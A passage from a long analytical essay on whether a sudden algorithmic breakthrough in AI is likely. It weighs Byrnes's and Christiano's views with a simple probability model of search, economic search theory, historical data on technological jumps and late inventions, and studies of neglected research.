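Byrnes's forecast also depends on LLMs not getting there first. He didn't defend this premise in the essay, but wrote that people would probably find out quite soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since reported rapid gains by public models in abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that the update, which added much longer tasks, found some abilities still growing exponentially.

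Suppose building a company took one person five years of full-time work, or about 10,000 hours, and models could already complete 40-hour tasks. If the length of task they could complete doubled every four months, they would reach 10,000 hours in about two years and eight months. This assumes that running a company is like a very long programming task, which METR's other tests give reason to doubt. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Founders make many similar judgments and may wait years to learn whether they were right.

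The results are evidence against the view that LLMs can manage only short tasks. They are weaker evidence against Byrnes's view, because his example requires good judgement over several years. Still, LLMs show no sign yet of reaching a limit, at least on tasks that a computer can check.

Byrnes made another prediction that is easier to test. He expected LLMs to help researchers find the new method only in the way that ordinary tools such as search engines or programming software do. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic, which develops Claude, was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. They calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold.

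That would be a lot for an ordinary tool, but outsiders can't check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Faster progress along the existing route also doesn't show that LLMs can invent a different one. Lifland and colleagues expect an AI in 2027 that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such a system might find the new method itself. Byrnes had considered this and said it would hardly change his concerns, which are mostly about what happens after the discovery.

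### Sutskever's bet on a new method

Ilya Sutskever also thinks LLMs lack something important, and he has billions of dollars to look for it. He co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom, and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. He now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In a November 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) gives his rough history of the field, with an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and another age of research from 2026.

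Sutskever, like Byrnes, draws his evidence from how well people learn. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* reports his suggestion that emotions may help by acting as a "value function", a running estimate of how well things are going before the final result is in. But Sutskever wants a lot of computing power to develop his ideas, whereas Byrnes expects the right method to need very little.

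Investors have taken the bet seriously. SSI had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), up from $3 billion at the time of the interview. A Chinese article, Yu Yang's *Nvidia Spent $5 Billion on Ilya Sutskever, the Father of GPT* (2026), reports that Nvidia invested after getting rare access to SSI's confidential research, and seems to have concluded that the company had made important progress. But Nvidia had other reasons to invest. SSI had mainly used Google's chips, and the deal moved it to Nvidia's.

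SSI has not disclosed what it has found. Assaf Gilead's Hebrew article *Investment from Nvidia and a Launch Date* (2026) describes a product meant to overcome the memory limits of existing models and adapt to each user in real time. If the product works, Byrnes could say that LLMs had been missing something important, while Christiano could say that the new method had attracted billions of dollars in investment before it changed the world, as he predicted.

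## Where the two views part, set out in a model of search

A success at Safe Superintelligence would be consistent with both views because each combines several claims. Two forecasters can agree about how well a field searches but disagree about whether anything big is left to find, or whether a discovery would take effect all at once. Separating these claims shows which ones change a forecast the most.

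### The points in dispute

Both sides accept that a bigger field makes more discoveries, but one disagreement is over how much investment raises the finding rate for simple ideas. The finding rate is the yearly rate at which a field would find a method that exists but is still unfound. At a rate of 0.05, the field has about a 5 per cent chance of finding the method each year and would take 20 years on average.

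In September 2021, Christiano said that clever ideas bring smaller gains as an area grows. He expected that within a few years, a single innovation worth as much as a fourfold increase in computation would greatly surprise him. Yudkowsky thought there were many more ideas like the transformer to find, but was less sure that anyone was paying people to look for them rather than to do work with a predictable payoff. A reader of *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a transcript from the same debate, argued that a tiny minority of people have most of the good technical insights into important problems. If so, hiring ten times as many researchers could increase the rate of discovery much less than tenfold, unless the hiring also attracts more of that minority.

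The two sides also disagree about whether weaker versions of a method would be worth using. Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse AI will probably come first because it is easier to work out. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), which offers the cortex as proof of a better algorithm, explains why the worse version might attract little interest. LLMs became useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Few people would pay for it until it could do something that LLMs can't. Byrnes thinks anything that could stop such a system from surpassing people would also stop it from reaching that point.

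A long reply to the essay objects that developers could combine an early version with an LLM, or train it on human writing, and so profit from it sooner. The reply also points out that Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computation to get from skilled human play to far beyond it. Developers would have a motive to combine the two, but whether they could depends on whether the early version adds something the LLM lacks.

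Forecasters also disagree about whether one simple method could produce general intelligence. Bensinger doubted that the history of other technologies could settle this. Carl Shulman replied that this history covers a vast number of ideas, including some in computer science, and that their value is not very concentrated. He therefore thought that a huge leap from one algorithm just as AI was starting to speed up its own development would be an additional, unlikely event.

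Yudkowsky himself expected AGI to need at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four. The number matters because a field with a 63 per cent chance of finding any one missing idea within five years has only a 25 per cent chance of finding three independent ones in that time. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander asks how much of a new paradigm AGI would need, and lists the landmarks on the way to modern LLMs, from neural networks in the 1950s to chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. A change no bigger than chain-of-thought reasoning would be an addition to LLMs, while one that replaced neural networks would mean starting almost from the beginning.

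### The chance that a method is still hidden

A small model can combine the dispute about existence with the dispute about search. Let $p$ be the chance, before anyone starts looking, that a simple and powerful method exists. Let $h$ be the finding rate and $t$ the number of years for which the field has been searching. If the method exists, the chance that nobody has found it after $t$ years is $e^{-ht}$. If it doesn't exist, nobody will ever find it. So for a field that has found nothing yet, the chance that the method exists and is unfound is

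$$\frac{p\,e^{-ht}}{p\,e^{-ht} + 1 - p}$$

Multiplying this by $1 - e^{-5h}$ gives the chance that the field will find it within the next five years.

If $p$ is 0.3, 300 out of 1,000 hypothetical fields contain such a method. At a finding rate of 0.05 a year, researchers find it within fifteen years in about 158 of the 300 fields, leaving 142 where they haven't. An outsider can't tell whether a field where nothing has been found is one of those 142 or one of the 700 with nothing to find. The chance that it still has a method to find is therefore 142 in 842, or 17 per cent. Researchers will find the method in about 31 of the 142 fields in the next five years, which is 3.7 per cent of the 842.

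The table repeats the calculation for a field that searches much worse and one that searches much better. Its last column assumes that the method became feasible only three years ago.

| Finding rate | Average wait if the method exists | Chance that it exists unfound after 15 years | Chance of finding it in the next 5 years | The same chance after only 3 years of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 years | 27% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
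| 0.05 | 20 years | 17% | 3.7% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 2% | 1.3% | 12% |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody can measure the finding rate for a method that nobody has found, but the pattern is useful. After fifteen years, a field that searches well has probably found the method already, and one that searches very badly will probably keep missing it. Arguing that AI researchers search very badly therefore adds little support to the view that a sudden discovery is coming soon. With a 30 per cent chance that the method exists, no finding rate gives more than a 3.9 per cent chance of discovery in the next five years. That chance peaks at a rate of about 0.065 a year, where the average wait is roughly as long as the field has already been looking.

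Beliefs about whether the method exists make a bigger difference than the finding rate. At a finding rate of 0.05, a sceptic who initially gives it a 5 per cent chance of existing gets a five-year chance of 0.5 per cent. A believer who initially gives it 80 per cent gets 14 per cent, or 27 times as much. Changing the finding rate from 0.01 to 0.2 changes the fifteen-year result by at most a factor of three.

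A forecaster who doesn't know the finding rate can start by giving equal weight to all three rates in the table. The longer the search fails, the more likely the low rates become, because a method that is easy to find would probably have turned up. After fifteen years without a discovery, if the method exists, there is a 62 per cent chance that the rate is 0.01 and less than a 4 per cent chance that it is 0.2. The overall chance of finding it within the next five years is 2.1 per cent.

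The model gives the chance of a discovery, but a discovery need not cause a jump. If weaker versions of the method are useful, developers will adopt them first, so the gain will come gradually. Those versions would also raise the finding rate by showing researchers where to look. So anyone who thinks a method would arrive without warning should also expect researchers to take longer to find it.

### When the search began

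Years of search count only from when the method became feasible. If that happened three years ago, a finding rate of 0.2 gives a 12 per cent chance of discovery within the next five years, compared with 1.3 per cent if the method had been feasible for fifteen years. In the recent case, the field that searches well is the most likely to produce a surprise. Someone who holds the efficient-search view can therefore worry little about old opportunities and still take new ones seriously.

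Growing investment has a similar effect. If a field's search effort has doubled every two years, fifteen years of it add up to only about three years at today's level of effort, so the field's long history is weak evidence of a thorough search. With the finding rate now at 0.2, the chance of discovery in the next five years is again about 12 per cent even if effort stops growing, and a further tenfold rise in effort would raise it further.

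The right starting date depends on what the method needs. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need about a thousandth of the computation that developers used to train leading LLMs in 2022, and large laboratories had access to that much well before 2020. The less computing power the method needs, the longer it has been within reach, and the more it counts against Byrnes that nobody has found it. He can answer that researchers lacked the necessary knowledge about brains, which would move the starting date later. But if they still lack it, the method doesn't yet count as feasible, and its discovery will have to wait for neuroscience.

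### Why a short idea can take a long time

A method that takes 200 bits to write down is only about as long as 25 characters of text. But there are $2^{200}$ strings of that length, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. A computer that checked $10^{18}$ of them every second would need about $5 \times 10^{34}$ years to check them all.

Researchers can use theory and experience to rule out almost every string, and partial success can guide them towards the right one, like the clicks of the combination lock. The finding rate therefore depends far more on these hints than on the length of the final description. The reply to Byrnes makes a similar point about LLMs, whose main ideas would fit in a 30-page guide but took many years of research to work out.

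A method's description can also get shorter when a field invents a useful building block, because researchers can then refer to the block by name instead of spelling it out. If new building blocks cut a description from 200 bits to 100, they shrink the number of possibilities by a factor of $2^{100}$. An idea that was almost impossible to find for decades may then become fairly easy to find, which is another reason to count the years of search from a late date.

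In AI, a small experiment may give no hint of a method's value, because some methods help mainly in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that removing important innovations from small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain, out of an estimated total of 22,000-fold. MIT FutureTech's own summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the past decade's gains to innovations that depend on scale.

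This could hide a good idea. If a method's saving doubled with every tenfold increase in computation and reached 64-fold in a full-sized run, a trial a million times smaller would show no saving. Its inventor would probably drop it, as would anyone else who tested it only at that scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the prevalence of such methods as weak evidence against predicting future algorithmic progress from past progress.

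### Which long shots are worth trying

Economists have studied a related problem, in which a searcher has to decide what to try first. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, considered a set of options, each with an unknown reward that the searcher can discover by paying a fee. Economists often picture them as closed boxes. Weitzman gave each box a reservation price $z$, which solves

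$$c = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(x - z,\, 0)\right]$$

where $c$ is the fee and $x$ the unknown reward. If the searcher already had a reward worth $z$, opening the box would be only just worth the fee. The best strategy is to open the box with the highest reservation price first and stop once the best reward so far is worth more than the reservation price of every box that is left.

If a box costs $c$ to open and holds either a prize $v$, with probability $q$, or nothing, its reservation price is $v - c/q$. Suppose two boxes each cost $1 million to open. The safe one has a 50 per cent chance of holding $10 million, and the long shot has a 5 per cent chance of holding $100 million. Each is worth $4 million on average after the cost of opening it, but their reservation prices are $8 million and $80 million. The searcher should open the long shot first, because if it succeeds there is no need to pay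 for the safe box. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023) describes a more surprising example of Weitzman's, in which the box to open later has a higher expected value, a lower cost and less risk than the box to open first.

This result supports the efficient-search view, because it implies that a rational field should start early on ideas that are easy to test and have huge possible rewards. But the searcher in the model keeps the whole prize and can keep searching after many failures, while a researcher who tries twenty long shots and gets nothing may lose their job. The searcher also knows which boxes exist and how likely each is to hold a prize, whereas an undiscovered method may be a box that nobody has noticed.

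*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) uses a version of Weitzman's model in which innovators combine existing elements. With $N$ elements there are $2^N$ combinations, so 200 elements give as many possibilities as the 200-bit description. Innovators use a theory, intuition or an AI system to rank the combinations by their chance of success. They test them in that order and stop when one succeeds, or when the next test would cost more than its expected value.

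The stopping rule shows how investment could raise the finding rate. If a test costs $1 million and success is worth $1 billion, innovators will test ideas with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. If success becomes worth $100 billion, they will test ideas with a chance as low as 1 in 100,000. More money therefore leads them to test ideas that previously looked slightly too unlikely. They still won't test an idea that has a one in a trillion chance according to the field's best theories, even if those theories are wrong.

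Ranking also changes the finding rate over time, because innovators try the best prospects first and their chance of success per test falls as they work down the list. The simple model keeps the finding rate constant, so it may be too optimistic about ideas that a field has missed for many years. A better theory can reverse the decline by moving a neglected idea to the top of the list. A sudden discovery might then follow years of failure even if the number of researchers stays the same.

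### Many researchers in the same places

A research field can have searched less than its size suggests. If 1,000 teams each pick one of 1,000 equally promising areas at random, together they will cover about 632 areas. If the teams instead copy one another in groups of ten, they make only 100 separate choices and cover about 95 areas.

An outsider who counted all 1,000 teams as independent might estimate a finding rate of 0.2 when the real rate was 0.02. After fifteen years, with the same 30 per cent starting chance as before, the outsider would put the chance that an unfound method exists at 2 per cent instead of 24. The estimated chance of finding it in the next five years would differ much less, at 1.3 per cent instead of 2.3, because copying makes it much more likely that a method remains unfound but also slows its discovery.

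Researchers often have good reasons to stay close together. *Superhuman Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022) describes earlier models in which innovators make one small change at a time and keep whatever works better, until no small change helps. To find something better, they would have to jump to a distant design that might well be worse. The paper warns that researchers may run too few experiments in sparsely explored areas. Such experiments are less likely to succeed, but their data would help other people search.

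Competition pushes some researchers the other way. In an extension of their 2023 model, Agrawal and colleagues let scientists choose between crowded problems with big prizes and less crowded problems with smaller ones. If 100 equally good teams compete for a $10 billion prize, each wins $100 million on average, so a team would do better to work alone on a problem worth $200 million. But teams will switch only if they can see that the neglected problem is worth something, so a team that expects a method to fail won't try it, however few rivals it would have.

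An example from cryptography shows how much one dissenter can help. According to a reader of *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie was certain that two strangers could not agree on a secret key while somebody listened to everything they sent. Ralph Merkle had already worked out a way to do it, but hardly anyone understood or liked the idea. Diffie didn't know the details, only that Merkle thought it could be done. The disagreement bothered him so much that he kept working on the problem until he solved it. If Merkle had shared the usual opinion, adding him to the field would have made little difference.

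### Rarer records and smaller records

Christiano's claim that clever ideas bring smaller gains as a field grows could mean that big improvements become rarer per researcher, or that each improvement becomes smaller. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) gives evidence for the first reading. The number of people working in research in the United States had risen sixfold in four decades, yet patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In Kortum's model, researchers draw new techniques from a probability distribution, and a technique is a breakthrough only if it beats the best one so far, so breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances.

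In the simplest case, every idea is a draw from the same distribution. The hundredth idea then has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far, and the millionth has a one in a million chance. Going from 1,000 ideas to 2,000 should bring as many new records as going from one million to two million, about 0.7 on average. To keep setting records at a steady pace, a field has to keep multiplying its effort.

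The size of those records depends on how the quality of ideas is distributed. If it follows a Pareto distribution, in which extremely good ideas are rare but not vanishingly so, the chance that a new record is at least twice as good as the old one stays the same however high the old record is. With an exponent of 2, that chance is one in four. If quality instead follows an exponential distribution, in which very good ideas are much rarer, the chance falls as the record rises. It is 14 per cent when the old record is twice as good as an average idea, and about 1 in 22,000 when the old record is ten times as good.

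In the Pareto case, heavy investment uses up the easy records, but the remaining ones can still be enormous, as the inefficient-search view requires. In the exponential case, large gains come early. We can't tell from steady past growth which case applies. In a model like Kortum's, growth at a constant percentage rate requires a Pareto distribution among the best ideas. But Agrawal and colleagues note that the economist Charles Jones later obtained the same growth from distributions in which very good ideas are much rarer, if the number of combinations to try increases fast enough.

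## How often technology has jumped, and inventions that came late

Models like Kortum's allow very large late discoveries as easily as a long run of small ones, so we have to look at what inventors have actually found to choose between them. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent disputes about the future of AI are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change rather than about the technology itself, though researchers can at least count part of that history.

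### Ten jumps worth a century each

AI Impacts made the most detailed count of technological jumps. Its researchers collected suggestions for inventions that might have caused a jump, and looked for a measure that each invention should have improved, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day.

The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 jumps of more than ten years. These came from 63 events, since one event can raise several measures. Ten events caused clear jumps of more than a century, and five caused clear jumps of ten to a hundred years. The other 48 stood out only from trends that were too short, noisy or patchy to trust. For example, cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each look more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but the group may not know about earlier gins that were nearly as good.

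*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) discusses what might have caused the ten large jumps, though only tentatively for several of them. The last column of the table is based mainly on that discussion.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 | A decision to build bigger |
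| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | A decision to build bigger |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | An existing technology crossing the ocean |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The same, after years of fundraising |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Giving up accuracy and payload for range |
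| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | An existing technology crossing the ocean |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | More than 100 | A valuable site and a new theory of design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New physics and huge spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets reaching the necessary range |
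| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | A new kind of material |

Only nuclear weapons and the superconductor came mainly from a new discovery. Korzekwa (2022), who worked on the same investigation, says in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that many records for ships and buildings needed no new methods or materials, just someone with the means and desire to build something large. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds and lost money for years. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who studied ship sizes independently, found in *Discontinuous Progress* that nobody built a longer ship until 1899. But the *Great Eastern*'s 400-year jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years if ship sizes were already growing at an accelerating rate.

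The speed record for crossing the Atlantic shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this did not affect the record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best liner, and the record reflected sixteen years of improvements at once. Missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, which Grace thinks anyone watching the trends for rockets and aeroplanes could plausibly have predicted.

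The practical benefit often came later than the record. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner, and the cable failed within weeks. Alcock and Brown's transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing in Ireland. Korzekwa considers nuclear weapons the clearest exception, because their designers had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from very scarce materials. But poor first versions tend to improve fast. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump.

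High-temperature superconductors are the best example of an idea that a field had missed. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. After the first discovery in 1911, physicists raised the record temperature by about 0.4 degrees a year, and they thought the standard theory, published in 1957, ruled out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, and in 1987 a related one, YBCO, worked above 90 kelvin. Chemists can make YBCO by mixing and baking a few powders, so they could probably have made it decades earlier. Many physicists wanted a warmer superconductor, but most had looked among metals and alloys. YBCO is brittle and hard to turn into wire, so its effect on industry came much more slowly than the jump in the record.

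### From ten jumps to a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one clear jump of more than a century. AI Impacts treats such figures as a loose upper bound because it picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Picking trends this way can greatly inflate the rate. If 30 out of 1,000 trends contain a jump, and people suggest 15 of those 30 along with 30 of the other 970, then one third of the suggested trends will contain a jump, although the true rate is 3 per cent. Grace still came to think that jumps were more common than she had believed, partly because the group found many where it wasn't looking for them.

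The right base rate also depends on the question. Clear jumps of more than a century's progress happened about once per thousand years in each trend, yet they made up 14 per cent of all progress on average. The first figure is the better starting point for estimating the chance of a jump next year, and the second for estimating the chance that AI will pass a particular level of ability in a jump. If a measure climbs from 0 to 100 and gains 14 of those points in one step, it passes 14 per cent of the levels suddenly. The 14 per cent figure is also too high for technology in general, because it comes from the same selected trends.

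Jumps were much rarer in the measures people cared about most. AI Impacts classed 16 trends as features of a product, such as the size of a ship, and found an average of two large jumps in each, including unclear ones. It found none in the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job. Even nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. If the 15 trends with large jumps had been spread at random among all 38, the chance that none would be among those six is about 4 per cent. The result fits Christiano's expectation that progress is smoother where more people are trying to improve something, though six trends are very few.

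Several of the historical jumps came from a sudden rise in spending. In AI, the rise would have to be enormous to make much difference. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* considered a secret national project costing $1 trillion, at a time when leading AI projects cost about $100 million. The project would cost ten thousand times as much, but it would gain slightly less than four years of progress because AI developers were already increasing their use of computation so quickly.

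### A sample of fifty technologies

Sempere wrote that post to estimate a base rate from technologies that weren't chosen for their jumps. He took 50 from a Wikipedia list of histories and judged each one himself, mainly from its article. He thought 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He rated the actual or possible jump as big in 12 cases, or 24 per cent. Sempere posted his spreadsheet in reply when Shah and others used figures around 5 per cent in the 2021 conversations.

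With only 50 cases, chance alone could easily put the result anywhere between about 14 and 37 per cent, and Sempere suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. He guessed that a third of his 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 in 50. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already investigated seven of the technologies with big jumps and found clear, large jumps in three, which roughly fits that guess. But some of Sempere's categories were as broad as robotics, and a broad field can easily contain a jump even if most of its technologies have none.

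Shah thought 24 per cent was a reasonable chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history. For AI, he would have put the chance well below 5 per cent if he hadn't wanted to allow for being wrong about the whole question. But he was considering a jump at one particular time, around when AI reaches human-level ability. In Sempere's sample, the technologies that jumped took 88 years on average to do so, counting from 1750 or from their own beginning if that was later. Spreading a 24 per cent chance evenly over 88 years gives about 1.4 per cent for any particular five years. Shah also had in mind a far larger jump than most of those in the sample, as if the first bomb that could destroy a city had also destroyed the Earth.

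His other reasons were about AI itself. The field was about 60 years old and attracting a lot of effort, which should have used up the easy gains. He also repeated that he knew of nothing in AI like the new physics behind nuclear weapons. He thought people could have recognised such physics in advance, though he admitted this might be hindsight.

The argument from timing is weaker than the 1.4 per cent suggests, because a powerful new method might be what takes AI to human level. The jump would then come at the very moment Shah was asking about. Sempere put the chance of a large, clear jump in AI at 30 per cent, with about a 2 per cent chance each year if one was coming, but he said he had no principled method for this.

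Shah also questioned many of the 12 big jumps. Petroleum use jumped in the 1850s, but hardly anyone had been trying to maximise it, and he thought a better test would be how well people could heat their homes. Radar improved very quickly during the Second World War because governments spent so much on it, as the efficient-search view would predict. The Wright brothers' first powered flight was a jump from zero, but few people were working on the problem and the first aeroplane had little effect. AI Impacts sets such jumps aside, since every measure that starts at zero must have one.

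Sempere was referring to the MOSFET, a type of transistor invented in 1959 that later made modern chips possible. Shah pointed out that it was at first slower and less reliable than the existing type, and that engineers took decades to get the full benefit. Another reader checked historical data on how much computation a dollar could buy and found practically no change in the trend around 1959.

Printing is harder to dismiss. Sempere suggested that Europeans suddenly got much more out of a Chinese technique by applying it to a small alphabet. A reader replied that European printers almost certainly had no contact with Chinese ones, and that Johannes Gutenberg's way of mass-producing metal type had no Chinese precedent. Shah still counted printing as a jump, but he thought it happened partly because so few people had been trying. He estimated that Europeans spent about 25,000 person-years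 a year on copying manuscripts, and presumably far less on finding a better way. AI Impacts does not count printing as a clear jump in the price of books, because the switch from parchment to paper seems to have cut prices about as much not long before.

Of the 12, Shah accepted nuclear weapons, printing and spaceflight, and thought that rockets and aluminium might well belong with them. That would put the rate at about 10 per cent. But anyone who cuts down a list like this can favour their own view. A commenter on Sempere's post complained that, with enough hindsight and variables, people can make almost any development look continuous. European ships may have improved gradually, for example, but the commenter doubted that the Aztecs would have seen it that way.

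### Inventions that came late

A base rate for jumps doesn't show how long the ideas behind them had been feasible before someone found them. Byrnes offered four examples of late breakthroughs: wheeled suitcases, the torpedo bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. To support his argument about AI, an invention should have been feasible for years in a field where many people were looking for ideas, and should have had a large effect once someone found it.

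Wheeled suitcases were certainly feasible before 1972, when Bernard Sadow, who worked for an American luggage company, patented one. An airline pilot, Robert Plath, designed the familiar upright version with a long handle in 1987. Many people made and carried suitcases, but few had a job that involved rethinking them.

The torpedo bat comes from a more competitive industry. It is a baseball bat with its thickest part moved from the tip towards where the batter usually hits the ball. A woodworker could have made one a century ago, and professional teams pay millions of dollars for a slightly better hitter, yet the design became widely known only in 2025. Rich, competitive organisations can therefore miss a simple idea for a long time. But the bat makes at most a small difference, so few people had much reason to look for it.

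Bitcoin, which began in 2009, combined digital signatures, time-stamped records and puzzles that take a computer a lot of work to solve. Cryptographers had all of these by the late 1990s, so somebody could probably have designed it about ten years earlier. Only a small community was trying to create digital money without a bank. Bitcoin eventually had a large effect, but it took time. In May 2010 a programmer paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas, and by 2021 all bitcoins together were worth more than $1 trillion.

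Nuclear chain reactions had a much larger effect, but somebody produced one soon after they became feasible. *Strange even to the men who used them* (Wellerstein, 2026) traces the idea of atomic bombs to the novelist H. G. Wells, a quarter of a century before the discovery of nuclear fission. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a chain reaction would be possible if some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, but he didn't know of such an element. Physicists discovered fission in uranium in December 1938, and the first reactor ran four years later.

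Byrnes acknowledges that missing physics held back the chain reaction, and suggests that missing understanding may be holding back AI too. That is possible, but a method that depends on missing knowledge isn't yet feasible. The discovery of fission is a better example for him. Enrico Fermi's group bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and probably split it without realising, so a small field missed a major discovery for about four years.

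The bicycle is a popular example of a late invention. Karl Drais's running machine of 1817 had two wheels in line and no pedals, and a good carpenter could have built one centuries before. Few people seem to have been looking for such a machine, perhaps because nobody thought a rider could balance on it. Sempere rated its arrival as only a small jump. A bicycle practical enough for ordinary travel appeared in the 1880s. It relied on chains, light metal frames and, soon, air-filled tyres, which earlier workshops could not have made cheaply.

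Sometimes people find an idea and then neglect it. Korzekwa blames widespread scepticism and disagreement for a ten-year delay in developing penicillin. Alexander Fleming, who discovered it, insisted it was suitable only for treating surface infections.

None of these is a case of a heavily funded field overlooking a feasible idea that then changed a great deal at once. YBCO comes closer than any of Byrnes's examples. But a list of late inventions can include only those that somebody eventually made. It leaves out feasible ideas that nobody has thought of yet, so it understates how much fields miss.

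### What scientists leave untried

Studies of science can avoid part of this problem by looking at which experiments researchers choose. *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) analysed millions of biomedical articles published over 30 years, modelling knowledge as a network that scientists uncover one experiment at a time. Biomedical scientists mostly explored around molecules that were already important. This probably helped their careers, but in the model it slowed discovery, especially in mature fields. Scientists would have uncovered the network faster by taking more risks and repeating less of one another's work.

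In a companion study, *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) built a network of 181,078 chemicals with about 85 million links between them. They found that scientists published the riskier kinds of research less often, and that the proportions stayed stable from 1983 to 2008 even though the opportunities in biomedical chemistry had changed enormously. The links cover only about half a per cent of the possible pairs. Most of the other pairs are presumably worthless, so counting the untested pairs doesn't show how many good ideas are among them.

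A more direct study of neglected research, *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018), found that scientists still ignore highly promising human genes that they could study with existing technology. Possible reasons include grants, career prospects and the supply of experimental materials.

Drug companies also return to familiar proteins. *The Clinical Trials Puzzle* (2023) modeled how they choose the proteins that new drugs act on. Existing practice led to 1,121 different targets, with 175 drugs aimed at one protein. A strategy that followed connections between proteins reached 4,055 targets, with no more than ten drugs for each.

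These results support the inefficient-search view on coverage. They suggest that even in a well-funded field, many feasible experiments remain undone for reasons unrelated to their promise. But uncovering more links or testing more proteins isn't the same as finding a large, simple idea. And a company may return to a well-known protein because drugs that act on it work.

Evidence that progress takes more and more researchers is harder to assign to either side. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists compared growth in several industries with the number of researchers behind it. They reported in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Critics often object that they treat every doubling as equal output, although a doubling now adds billions of transistors to a chip, compared with thousands early on. *Boutique Science*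 describes two explanations for falling productivity per researcher. Scientists may have made the easy discoveries first, as the efficient-search view implies, or bureaucracy and the organisation of research may be slowing them down.

The growth of fields might itself contribute to slower progress. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected that researchers with too much to read would fall back on famous papers, and that so many new ideas would compete for attention that few could gain an audience. In a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers has a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's. At 100,000 papers a year the correlation is 0.74, so the ranking changes less from year to year.

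They also measured how disruptive each paper was. A paper is disruptive if later work tends to cite it without citing the research it built on. The share of new papers in the top 5 per cent for disruption fell from 8.8 per cent in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 3.6 per cent at 10,000 and 0.6 per cent at 100,000. These shares amount to 88, 360 and 600 papers a year, so fields with a hundred times as many papers produced only about seven times as many disruptive ones. If disruptive papers are a fair guide to important ideas, more investment does raise the finding rate, but by much less than the efficient-search view requires if investment is measured simply by the number of researchers.

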